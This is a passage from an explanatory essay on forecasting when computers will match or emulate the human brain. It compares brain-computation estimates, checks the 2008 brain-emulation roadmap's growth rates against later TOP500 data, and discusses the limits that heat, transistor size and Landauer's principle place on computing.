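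| Level of detail | What the model tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Neural populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spiking neurons | The firing of each neuron and the changing state of its synapses | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each small section of a neuron | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of signalling chemicals and other small molecules | 10^25 |
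| Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes | 10^26 |
| Protein complexes | The states of proteins that have joined together | 10^27 |
| Distribution of complexes | Where those proteins are inside the cell | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | The position of every molecule | 10^43 |

For electrophysiology, they divided the brain's neurons into 10^15 small sections and allowed 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second, which gives 10^22 operations per second. Carlsmith noticed an error in the entry for spiking neurons. It uses 10^15 connections, 10 operations and 1,000 updates per second, which multiply to 10^19, ten times the printed figure.

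Carlsmith also counted spiking neurons and synapses, yet his central figure is 1,000 times lower than the one in the table. Much of the gap comes from how often each estimate has the computer update a synapse. Carlsmith counted operations only when a spike reaches a synapse, at most about once a second, while Sandberg and Bostrom counted them for every synapse 1,000 times a second, whether or not anything is happening there. This difference alone adds three or four powers of ten. Some simulation programs already update synapses only when a spike arrives, so the higher figure partly reflects how the software is written.

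The requirement also depends heavily on how finely the simulation divides the brain. The blog post *On Kurzweil's estimates of computer power required for mind uploading* (dmytry, 2013) calls the usual figures far too low and compares simulating a brain to simulating the weather. It suggests a grid of cells 50 nanometres wide, with 10,000 updates per second and 100 operations per cell for each update. A human brain would fill about 10^19 such cells, so the total is about 10^25 FLOP/s. This matches the metabolome row in the table, but the match means little because the author says only that the brain may need such a grid. A grid ten times coarser in each direction would cut the total by a factor of 1,000.

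Researchers have now run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, describe one by Wenlian Lu and colleagues that ran on more than 14,000 graphics processors. It had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses, and used roughly a tenth of the speed of a 10^18 FLOP/s machine. Wang and Aimone conclude that today's largest supercomputers are about big enough to model every synapse. But Lu's team used the same simplified model for every neuron and compared the results with brain scans that show activity only coarsely. Wang and Aimone expect the computing required to rise, perhaps greatly, as researchers add learning, random variation at synapses and realistic dendrites, but they say they can only speculate about how much.

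### Matching a brain, emulating one and training an AI

A forecast that a computer will "reach the power of the human brain" in a given year could mean that the hardware will be fast enough to do what a brain does, that it will be fast enough to run an emulation of a brain, or that there will be enough computing to train an AI with human abilities.

Running an emulation can take far more computing than the original system performs. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, a graphics chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors that each switch up to 10^9 times a second. An engineer who did not understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per clock tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Simulating a brain molecule by molecule could waste even more computing. The brain runs on about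 20 watts, and because erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, it can erase at most roughly 10^22 bits per second. A molecular simulation would perform 10^43 operations per second.

An AI does not need to copy the brain's mechanisms, so the emulation figures are a poor guide to when AI will arrive. Even the lower figures only estimate how much computing would probably be enough, and less might do. Carlsmith compares his task to estimating the bricks needed for a bridge by counting those in an existing one. If that bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need fewer. Using the lower figures to forecast mind uploading would be the opposite mistake, because a computer that can do everything a brain does may still be much too slow to emulate a particular person.

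Training an AI needs a separate calculation, because the total number of operations matters rather than the number per second. ResNet-152, a program that recognises objects in photographs, uses about 10^10 operations to classify one image, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many. A V100 running at full speed could classify an image in a ten-thousandth of a second, but would take about 28 hours to train the program.

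The same difference matters for an AI as capable as a person. Suppose it needs 10^15 FLOP/s to run and 10^24 operations to train. A 10^15 FLOP/s machine could run the finished AI but would need about 30 years to train it, while a 10^18 FLOP/s machine could train it in under 12 days. Moravec and Kurzweil both predicted when hardware could run such a system. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his work in a forecast based on training requirements instead.

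All these figures also assume that the computer has enough memory and can send data between its processors fast enough. Otherwise, a machine with enough FLOP/s may still be unable to run the simulation. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so his program had to recreate the connections at every step. Wang and Aimone write that when a brain simulation is spread over many processors, sending signals between them soon takes more resources than computing what each neuron does.

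### Do exponential trends forgive a wrong requirement?

Forecasters have a standard reply to all this uncertainty: a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only one decade time. Sandberg and Bostrom, who put that at about five years, concluded that "exact numbers are not necessary". At five years per power of ten, uncertainty about the requirement turns into uncertainty about the date as follows:

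| Source of uncertainty | Range in FLOP/s | Powers of ten | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenfold error | for example, 10^15 to 10^16 | 1 | 5 |
| Kurzweil's figures for equal function and for simulation | 10^16 to 10^19 | 3 | 15 |
| Carlsmith's range | 10^13 to 10^17 | 4 | 20 |
| Neural populations to single molecules | 10^15 to 10^43 | 28 | 140 |

The reply is sound for errors of a factor of ten or a hundred. If a forecaster expects a technology in 60 years and has miscounted the brain's synapses by a factor of ten, the resulting five-year error hardly matters. It matters much more if the forecast is for eight years from now.

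The reply fails when the forecaster may have chosen the wrong level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom made their remark about their rough counts of parts within each level, and they showed the larger uncertainty by giving each level its own dates. A forecaster who picks one level and says that exponential growth will absorb any mistake hides that uncertainty. Even at the fastest growth rate Sandberg and Bostrom used, a tenfold gain every 3.7 years, it would take more than a century to go from enough computing to simulate neural populations to enough to simulate single molecules.

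Few experts think that an emulation would have to track every molecule, so 140 years overstates the practical disagreement. Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled participants at their 2007 workshop, and the consensus was that an emulation needs a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and the metabolome. The computing required still ranges from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, a difference of 35 years. Two participants thought less detail might be enough, and two thought early emulations might have to model the states or positions of proteins. Carlsmith suspects that those who chose to attend were not typical of the field.

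A higher requirement also means that the trend has to last longer. If the true figure is 10^25 and not 10^18, the predicted date is 35 years later, but only if computing keeps growing at the same rate throughout that time. If growth stops first, the prediction fails entirely.

### Why nobody knows which level is enough

An emulation can leave out small details if they don't affect what happens on a larger scale. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. For example, software that emulates an old computer has to reproduce its bits but can ignore the electric currents in its circuits. A turbulent fluid has no such separation, so a simulation that leaves out the small swirls will get the large ones wrong. Nobody has shown whether the brain has a scale separation, or where it lies. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is not feasible if the brain has none.

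Studies of single neurons support both low and high estimates. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic description of the electric currents in a neuron, takes about 1,200 operations to simulate one millisecond. Izhikevich devised a simpler model that takes 13 and, by his count, can reproduce slightly more of the ways real neurons behave. This suggests that much of the detail is unnecessary. But in 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer neural network to accurately predict the output of a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cerebral cortex. By Carlsmith's estimate, that network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, which would come to 2 × 10^21 for a whole brain. When the researchers removed the effects of one type of receptor, a much smaller network was enough. They also thought that a smaller network might eventually match the full neuron.

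Experiments can't yet settle the matter, because scientists can't record or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once. For most circuits in the brain, they also don't know what task the circuit performs, so they can't check whether a simplified model still performs it. Better instruments may not be enough. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor in which they could observe and alter every part. The methods revealed patterns in the data but not how the chip processes information.

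With so little evidence, experts tend to start from different assumptions. Carlsmith found that some trust simple models until someone shows that they fail, while others assume that biological detail matters unless shown otherwise. The level of detail needed also depends on the goal. John Fiala, a workshop participant, thought that an emulation would need to model at least spiking neurons to capture what is specific to one person's brain, and probably the metabolome or finer detail to capture everything that its neurons compute.

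Several kinds of evidence would narrow the range. Sandberg and Bostrom propose simulating the same piece of brain at several levels of detail and comparing the results. Ideally, researchers would start with the most detailed model they can build and remove details until its behaviour changes. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest trying to teach a single real neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would show that simple models of neurons leave out a great deal.

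A working emulation of a small animal would help more, since it would show that the emulation's level of detail is enough for at least one nervous system. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, and a lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

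Forecasters of AI can avoid part of this problem by measuring how much computing existing systems use to do a task. Carlsmith's example is EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that uses about 10^9 operations per image and is roughly as accurate as a person on a standard test with 1,000 categories. But people do much more with their eyes than classify pictures, so a forecaster who scales this figure up to the whole brain faces the same difficulty Moravec did with the retina.

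## How errors in the growth rate move the date

A forecaster who has the right requirement can still miss the date by decades if the growth rate is wrong. In the date formula, the wait is a product of two numbers:

wait = decade time × gap

The gap is the logarithm in that formula, the number of tenfold increases still needed. Because the wait is a product, any percentage error in the decade time becomes the same percentage error in the wait. If computing really takes six years to rise tenfold and the forecaster assumed five, the wait is 20% longer than forecast. In years, the error equals the gap times the error in the decade time, so it grows with the distance to the requirement:

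| Gap | Wait if the decade time is 4 years | 5 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 powers of ten (a thousandfold) | 12 years | 15 years | 18 years |
| 6 powers of ten (a millionfold) | 24 years | 30 years | 36 years |
| 10 powers of ten (ten billionfold) | 40 years | 50 years | 60 years |

A quantity that takes four, five or six years to grow tenfold is growing at 78%, 58% or 47% a year, respectively. Someone looking at a few years of noisy data could easily confuse the last two rates, and if the quantity still has to grow by ten powers of ten, that mistake moves the forecast date by ten years.

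A tenfold error in the requirement, by contrast, moves the date by one decade time, however far away the technology is. If the decade time is five years, the date moves by five years. Getting the decade time wrong by one year moves the date by three years if the gap is three orders of magnitude, and by ten years if the gap is ten.

Uncertainty about the growth rate also extends the range of possible dates further later than earlier. If progress, counted in powers of ten per year, is 20% faster than measured, the wait is 17% shorter, but if progress is 20% slower, the wait is 25% longer.

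A slow trend can cause a long delay even when the gap is small. Using figures from the late 1980s onwards, Sandberg and Bostrom found a decade time of 18.9 years for the speed at which computers fetch data from memory, so a project that needed tenfold faster access would wait about 19 years. Processing power per dollar, at a decade time of 3.7 years, would rise a hundred-thousandfold in that time. They suggest avoiding the delay by using many processors, each with its own memory.

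### The growth rates in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for brain emulation is a good place to try the rule, because they printed the formulas behind their dates. For commodity computers (ordinary machines sold off the shelf), they started from historical prices and measured how many instructions per second a dollar would buy. This rose tenfold every 5.6 years. In their data, floating-point speed grows a little more slowly than instruction speed, so they multiplied the exponent by 0.88:

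MFLOPS per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88(t − 2007)/D)

One MFLOPS is a million FLOP/s, t is the calendar year, D is the decade time for instructions, and dollar amounts are in 2007 dollars. The decade time for floating-point speed is 5.6 / 0.88, or 6.4 years.

Suppose a project has $1 million for a computer and needs 10^22 FLOP/s, their figure for an emulation that follows the electrical state of each part of a neuron. Each dollar then has to buy 10^16 FLOP/s, or 10^10 MFLOPS:

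gap = log10(10^10 / 2.33) = 9.63

wait = 9.63 × 5.6 / 0.88 = 61 years

Counting from 2007, that gives 2068, the date in their table. They also wrote that D lies between 3.5 and 8.7 years "with 95% confidence". The same calculation with those two values gives 2045 and 2102, a range of 57 years.

The much wider range is mislabeled as a 95% interval. It comes from separate lines fitted to 20-year stretches of the record. The actual 95% interval for the decade time, calculated by bootstrapping (refitting the line to many random resamplings of the data), was only 5.3 to 5.9 years, which gives dates from 2065 to 2072.

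The narrow range shows how precisely the data fix the average growth rate over the whole record, while the wide range shows how far the rate has moved from that average for 20 years at a time. A 61-year forecast should allow for such shifts, so the narrow range greatly understates the uncertainty. The wide range may overstate it, since its end points assume that computing grows at its fastest or slowest historical rate for the entire wait. The calculation also doesn't justify calling the wide range a 95% range.

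Converting instructions to floating-point operations adds its own error. Sandberg and Bostrom also measured floating-point speed per dollar directly, using Linpack, a standard test in which computers solve large systems of equations. The decade time was 7.7 years, with a bootstrap interval of 6.5 to 9.2. From the same 2007 starting level, a decade time of 7.7 years moves the date from 2068 to 2081.

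### A $100 million computer in a $1 million column

A second column in the same table uses the trend in supercomputers and gives 2033 for 10^22 FLOP/s. Its heading also says $1 million. But the roadmap's own formula for supercomputing per dollar starts at 10.26 MFLOPS per dollar in 2008 and has a decade time of 3.7 years, which gives a different date:

wait = 3.7 × log10(10^10 / 10.26) = 33 years

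That is 2041. To get 2033, one has to start from the full speed of Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008:

wait = 3.7 × log10(10^22 / (1.026 × 10^15)) = 26 years

The second calculation gives a date late in 2033, and it also reproduces the other six future dates in the column if we drop the fractions of a year. So the column gives the years in which a project could match each requirement for the price of Roadrunner, which Sandberg and Bostrom put at about $100 million. The stated budget is a hundredth of that, so it buys a computer two powers of ten slower. At 3.7 years per power of ten, the printed dates are about seven years too early for that budget. Jackson and Jackson (2008), in *IBM Computer Achieves Petaflop Performance*, put Roadrunner's price at around $130 million, which would add less than half a year to the error.

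The slip matters more for readers who follow the note under the table and subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates for a "Manhattan project" that spends $1 billion. That adjustment is right for an increase from $1 million, but $1 billion is only about ten times the price of Roadrunner. For a 10^22 FLOP/s machine, the adjustment gives 2022 from the printed date and 2030 from the corrected one. The fastest computer on the TOP500 list in June 2022, Frontier, was about 9,000 times slower than that.

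A wrong starting level shifts every date in the column by the same seven years, but the difference in growth rates moves the two columns further apart as the computing requirement rises. With the supercomputer dates corrected, the columns are 16 years apart for a requirement of 10^18 FLOP/s, 27 years apart for 10^22, and 83 years apart for 10^43.

The growth rate also determines how much warning an animal emulation would give of a human one. A mouse brain has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human brain. If the computing needed scales with the number of synapses, a computer able to emulate a mouse brain would come 19 years before one able to emulate a human brain at the commodity rate, but only 11 years before at the supercomputer rate.

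### How the rates held up

Eighteen years of later lists now make it possible to check the supercomputer rates. TOP500 published the starting figures in June 2008, and TOP500 published the latest ones used here in June 2026:

| Speed in FLOP/s | June 2008 | June 2026 | Decade time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest computer | 1.03 × 10^15 | 2.20 × 10^18 | 5.4 years |
| All 500 combined | 1.17 × 10^16 | 1.87 × 10^19 | 5.6 years |
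| 500th-fastest computer | 9.0 × 10^12 | 2.66 × 10^15 | 7.3 years |

Sandberg and Bostrom used a tenfold growth time of 3.7 years for supercomputers generally and 3.92 years for the 500th-fastest, which they thought a brain emulation project would very probably be able to use. Their formula for the 500th-fastest machine gives 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2026, but the real one was about 130 times slower. The November 2026 TOP500 list had the same ten leaders as June's and only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, according to news shown beside TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

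If the fastest computer keeps improving at its rate since 2008, it will reach 10^22 FLOP/s in about 2046. The roadmap's rate gives 2033 for the same starting machine and requirement, so the 13-year difference comes entirely from the growth rate. Sandberg and Bostrom recognized this risk, noting that supercomputers were improving faster than other machines because builders kept adding processors, and that energy, cooling and space might soon become obstacles.

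Prices are harder to check because few buyers publish them. The price of El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is public. The Department of Energy's *DOE’s NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (2019) announced a price of $600 million, and Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) gave the same figure when the machine was dedicated. At 1.809 × 10^18 FLOP/s, El Capitan provides about 3,000 MFLOPS per dollar. For 2025, the roadmap's commodity formula gives about 1,600 MFLOPS per dollar, and its supercomputer formula gives about 400,000.

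So the cautious formula was too low by a factor of about two, and the optimistic one was too high by a factor of more than 130. Adjusting El Capitan's price for inflation would change both comparisons somewhat, but the optimistic formula would still be much too high. Between Roadrunner and El Capitan, speed per dollar rose tenfold about every 6.5 years. If that rate continued from El Capitan onward, $1 million would buy 10^22 FLOP/s in about 2067, almost exactly the roadmap's commodity date. Two machines are weak evidence for a trend, and some of that agreement is probably luck.

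The figures also depend on how precise the calculations must be. El Capitan runs more than nine times faster on a benchmark that allows lower precision. If a brain emulation could run at that lower precision, the date would come about six years earlier.

### How far ordinary noise can move a date

Technologies don't improve by the same percentage every year, and a forecaster needs to know how much the ordinary ups and downs matter. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for costs that fall exponentially. In their model, a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift:

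log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock

The drift is the average yearly change, and K is the standard deviation of the shocks. The logarithms are natural, so a drift of −0.50 means that the cost falls by 39% a year. The model treats shocks as permanent, so if a factory fire makes a component 10% more expensive than expected this year, that 10% carries into every later year. Forecasters who instead fit a straight line to the logarithms usually assume that each year's deviation is temporary and that the cost will return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecasts better on average, especially over short periods.

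The forecast extends the latest cost at the average of the past m yearly changes. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the window, because the costs between them cancel out. An unusual first or last year therefore affects the forecast in full.

The expected squared error in the log cost, τ years ahead, is:

squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks. Each year adds another independent shock, so their variances add up. This term remains even if the forecaster knows the drift perfectly.

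The τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the drift. The estimate is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecaster applies it to each of the τ years, so the resulting error grows in proportion to τ and its square in proportion to τ². The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as many years ahead as the data go back. Beyond that, most of the expected error comes from uncertainty about the past rate.

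Their data on transistors cover 38 years, which gives 37 yearly changes. Costs fell at a drift of 0.50 a year, with a K of 0.24. A millionfold fall is 13.8 on the natural logarithmic scale, so the wait is:

13.8 / 0.50 = 28 years

The typical error in the log cost at that point is:

0.24 × √(27.6 + 27.6²/37) = 1.67

That error of 1.67 is a factor of about five in cost. Transistors get that much cheaper in about 3.3 years (1.67 divided by the drift of 0.50), so the forecast is 28 years, give or take roughly three. If the model is right, there is about a two-thirds chance that the real date falls inside that range.

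With only five past changes, the term for measuring the drift becomes much larger:

0.24 × √(27.6 + 27.6²/5) = 3.22

The error is now 6.4 years, nearly twice as large, even if the forecaster already knows K. According to Farmer and Lafond's full formula, having to estimate K from the same five changes doubles the expected squared error, which raises the error to about nine years.

Transistors are unusually steady for a technology that improves so quickly. Across the 53 technologies in the study, those that improved faster had larger shocks, and the fitted relationship gives a K of about 0.40 for a technology with the transistor's drift. With that K and 37 past changes, the error would be about 5.6 years, which is still small compared with the 57-year range in the roadmap.

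### Testing the error bars on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the model with hindcasts, which are forecasts made using only the data available up to some past year and then scored against what happened next. They used records of chemicals, computer hardware, energy, household goods, food and DNA sequencing. For each technology, they started from every possible year, measured the drift from the previous five changes, and forecast every later year in the record up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

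The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice what the model predicted with independent shocks. Farmer and Lafond fixed this by letting the shocks persist, so that one year of faster improvement tends to be followed by another. They set the strength of this link at 0.63, where zero means independent shocks, and the model then matched the errors well at nearly all horizons. In the transistor example, the same correction increases the error from 3.3 years to about 4.5.

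The value 0.63 was chosen to match the errors, so the good fit is partly built in. Still, a single value had to fit 20 different horizons, and it could have failed. A more serious problem is that the correlation measured in the individual records averaged only about 0.25, which was too weak to explain the errors. The records are too short to measure this correlation well. Occasional changes in the underlying trends may also have made the errors larger.

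At long horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but up to 11 years ahead the difference was small enough to be chance. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes a comparison with the opposite result, in which costs fell faster than every method tested had predicted. The review also describes a test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. The test was a fair success, since the counts for 2014 to 2018 all fell within the predicted range, but the forecast covered only four years.

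How Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies in their study makes its results less reassuring for a forecast of superintelligence or mind uploading. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their full records showed no statistically significant improvement. The 13 included nuclear electricity, which got more expensive, and crude oil. A forecaster with only part of one of those records could not have known to leave it out. So the hindcasts measure how well the method works for technologies that did keep improving.

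The other difficulty is that all of Farmer and Lafond's forecasts more than 34 years ahead are for milk in the United States. They also tried forecasts up to 73 years ahead and say the results did not change significantly, but only milk, with 79 years of data, has a record longer than 40 years.

### When the trend itself changes

In the transistor example, a single bad year moves the date only a little. If costs fall by 0.24 less than usual, which is one typical shock, the date slips by 0.24/0.50, or about half a year. Later good years can cancel out the delay.

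A lasting change in the drift moves the date much further. Suppose that after ten years, the yearly fall in the log cost of transistors slows from 0.50 to 0.25. By then log cost has fallen by 5.0 of the 13.8 needed, and the remaining 8.8 takes another 35 years. The millionfold fall arrives after 45 years instead of 28, a delay more than five times the error that the model allowed for. The contrast is similar in the roadmap's real data, where uncertainty about the average rate spread the date over seven years and changes in the rate between 20-year stretches spread it over 57.

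How soon a forecaster could notice the change depends on how noisy the technology's yearly changes are. An average of n yearly changes has a standard error of K/√n. For transistors, the new average would be two standard errors below the old rate after about four years, which is enough to take the slowdown seriously. Solar panel prices are noisier relative to their drift. In Farmer and Lafond's data, they fell by 0.10 a year with a K of 0.15. If that drift dropped by half, the same test would take 36 years using price data alone.

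Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break and that their own data contain clear examples, but they did not model the breaks. They argue that the hindcasts already include the effects of breaks, and that breaks are too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. The hindcasts support this for periods of up to 20 years, averaged over many technologies. They offer much less support for a forecast 60 years ahead that depends on one trend. Farmer and Lafond also mention studies of computing over long periods, in which progress sped up, and conclude that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

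The possibility of a break also makes it harder to choose how much history to use. More data is always better if the drift is constant, but if it has changed, old data pull the estimate towards a rate that no longer applies. When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window from 4 changes to 16, the errors fell about as much as they would with a constant drift, which is a good reason not to trust a recent burst of growth too quickly. The roadmap's supercomputer rate came from 15 years of unusually fast progress. Its commodity rate came from a much longer record and gave the better forecast of El Capitan's speed per dollar.

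### Forecasting from production instead of time

Wright's law is another way to predict costs. It comes from a 1936 study of aircraft production and states that the cost of making one unit falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the total number ever made) doubles. A common explanation is that manufacturers learn from experience. If that is right, calendar time has no effect of its own, and costs stop falling when production stops.

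Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared forecasts from Wright's law with forecasts from an exponential trend in time, using 51 of the same technologies. The Wright's law forecasts were only slightly better, even though they had the large advantage of using the true production figures for the years being forecast.

Wright's law and Moore's law make the same forecast when cumulative production follows a smooth exponential. Production usually grows exponentially, and the cumulative total is usually smooth because one bad year barely affects it. In the transistor data, cumulative production grew at 0.58 a year on the natural logarithmic scale, doubling every 1.2 years, and each doubling cut the cost by about 45%. Multiplying that growth rate by the fitted exponent of Wright's law for transistors, 0.85, gives a cost decline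 of 0.49 a year, almost the same as the 0.50 measured directly.

Wright's law and an exponential trend in time give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If cumulative production of transistors grew only half as fast, Wright's law would predict a cost decline of about 0.25 a year, and a millionfold fall would take 56 years instead of 28. Until the slowdown appeared in prices, the exponential trend would still give 28 years. A forecaster using Wright's law can therefore predict a break in the cost trend before it shows up in the cost data.

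That warning is sound only if higher production lowers costs. It may, but lower costs also raise sales, which would produce the same pattern even if manufacturers learned nothing from experience. Lafond and colleagues stress that the causal link is not established, and they cite research on technologies that improved a great deal with little production experience. They recommend the time trend when production is likely to keep growing as before, since it is simpler and almost as accurate. Wright's law is more useful to a government or company that can choose how much to produce. Anyone who uses it to predict a year also has to forecast production, and an error in the growth rate of production moves the date in the same way as an error in the decade time.

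## Physical limits on computing trends

A computing trend might break because production slows or because engineers reach a physical limit. One of the trends that made computers faster has already reached such a limit, and forecasters can estimate roughly how far away the next ones are.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For about 30 years, making transistors smaller also made them faster without making the chip hotter. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out why in 1974, and engineers call the rule Dennard scaling. Suppose a manufacturer halves every dimension of a transistor and also halves its voltage. Then:

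- four times as many transistors fit on the same area
- each transistor can switch twice as fast
- each switch takes one-eighth of the energy, because energy is proportional to the capacitance (the charge stored per volt, which halves) times the square of the voltage (which falls to a quarter)
- each transistor uses a quarter of the power, since it spends one-eighth of the energy twice as often

Four times as many transistors, each using a quarter of the power, give off the same heat per square millimetre. Chip makers could therefore raise the clock speed (the number of steps a chip takes per second) with every generation.

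The rule failed in the mid-2000s because voltages nearly stopped falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is switched off. To run it at a lower voltage, engineers also have to lower the voltage at which it turns on, and in an ideal transistor at room temperature, each 60-millivolt reduction in that turn-on voltage raises the leakage tenfold. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites figures showing that leakage power grew from 0.01% of switching power in one-micrometre technology to about 10% at 100 nanometres. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and the industry's roadmap projects only a small drop, to 0.6.

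If a transistor's dimensions halve while its voltage stays fixed, each switch takes half as much energy as before, instead of an eighth. The heat per square millimetre would then quadruple if the clock speed doubled, and would double even if the clock speed stayed the same.

A fast PC processor ran at about 33 megahertz in 1990 and 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected roughly 6,000 gigahertz by 2026, but the fastest PC processors run at about 6.

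Chip makers used the extra transistors to do more work at once. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has a clock speed of 1.83 gigahertz, but it can complete about 540,000 operations on 16-bit numbers in each clock cycle. Doing many operations at once suits some tasks much better than others. Sandberg and Bostrom consider brain models naturally suited to it, because neurons all act at the same time.

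Ho and colleagues report that the energy efficiency of computing, measured in operations per joule, doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. The time needed for a tenfold improvement therefore rose from about five years to about nine.

Leakage was itself a bad trend to extrapolate. In the early 2000s, the chip industry predicted in its roadmap that leakage would account for most of a processor's power use by the end of the decade. Manufacturers then redesigned the transistor as a raised fin, which leaks far less, and in a 2014 study leakage accounted for under 2% of a processor's energy use.

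### How fast chips improve now

Performance per dollar is still rising quickly. In its *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated November 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips customers buy has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as customers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

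Energy efficiency has grown a little more slowly, doubling every two years according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the speed of a single AI chip has grown 36% a year.

The outlook for transistor size is much worse. Ho and colleagues report that the industry's 2022 roadmap projects that the distance between neighbouring transistor gates will fall from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. If transistors shrink by the same proportion in length and width, 1.6 times as many will fit in the same area.

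| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Decade time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar | 49% | 1.7 years | 5.8 years |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | 40% | 2 years | 6.8 years |
| Speed of an AI chip at 16 bits | 36% | 2.3 years | 7.5 years |
| Transistor density from shrinking alone, 2022–2037 roadmap | 3% | 22 years | 74 years |

The last row does not forecast overall density, because manufacturers can also raise density by rearranging or stacking transistors. It does show that the name "Moore's law" has become misleading. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* concludes that the law has either stalled already or will soon reach physical limits, depending on the measure.

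Some of the faster growth comes from sources that will run out. Rahman credits part of the progress to number formats designed for AI, which use fewer bits. Multiplying 4-bit numbers takes roughly a sixteenth of the circuitry needed for 16-bit numbers, but a manufacturer can switch from 16 bits to 4 only once.

### Heat and the size of atoms

Silicon's crystal structure repeats about every half a nanometre. Ho and colleagues collect estimates of the smallest workable gate, which range from 0.5 to 3 nanometres, and assume that a whole transistor is about five times as wide. That gives a minimum transistor width of 2.5 to 15 nanometres. Shrinking transistors from 48 nanometres to 15 would increase density tenfold, and shrinking them to 2.5 would increase it about 370-fold. If density doubled every two years, manufacturers would reach these limits in 7 to 17 years. At the roadmap's pace, they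 would take about 75 to 190 years.

Heat is the more immediate problem. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2004 study by Erik DeBenedictis, which found that heat would become the main obstacle for massively parallel computers after 10 to 20 years. DeBenedictis expected their performance to end up between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP/s. The fastest machine on the June 2026 TOP500 list, at 2.2 × 10^18, is near the bottom of that range.

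Engineers can spread processors out to cool them, but then signals take longer to travel between them. At the clock speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, light travels only 16 centimetres per cycle.

### The floor for present chip technology

The most detailed estimate of how far today's chips can improve comes from Ho and colleagues, who added up the two largest energy costs of a calculation, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

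energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The analysis used a range of values that future engineers might reach for each quantity, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and sampled at random from these ranges many times. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, equivalent to 2.9 × 10^14 at 16 bits. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule at 16 bits, which leaves room for about a 207-fold improvement. The results had a standard deviation of a factor of five, so anything from 40-fold to 1,000-fold is plausible.

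Wires account for much of the energy used in computing. A University of Cambridge course page calls their capacitance the "main enemy". According to Ho and colleagues, capacitance per unit length has hardly changed since 2007.

The estimate covers only conventional digital chips, not optical computing, carbon nanotubes, chips that calculate inside their memory, or circuits that recover the energy they use. Kurzweil was counting on a successor such as nanotubes, so he could accept the 207-fold figure and still expect his trend to continue.

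### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow that disorder to vanish, so it has to leave the computer as heat:

minimum heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.87 × 10^−21 joules. Experimenters confirmed the limit in 2012, according to *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021). Ho and colleagues put the energy needed to switch one of today's logic gates at 10^−16 to 10^−13 joules, at least about 35,000 times the minimum.

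To turn this into a limit on FLOP/s, a forecaster needs to know how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, reasons that an operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and returns one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Allowing for steps along the way, it rounds this up to 10. The same reasoning gives about 20 bits for a 16-bit operation:

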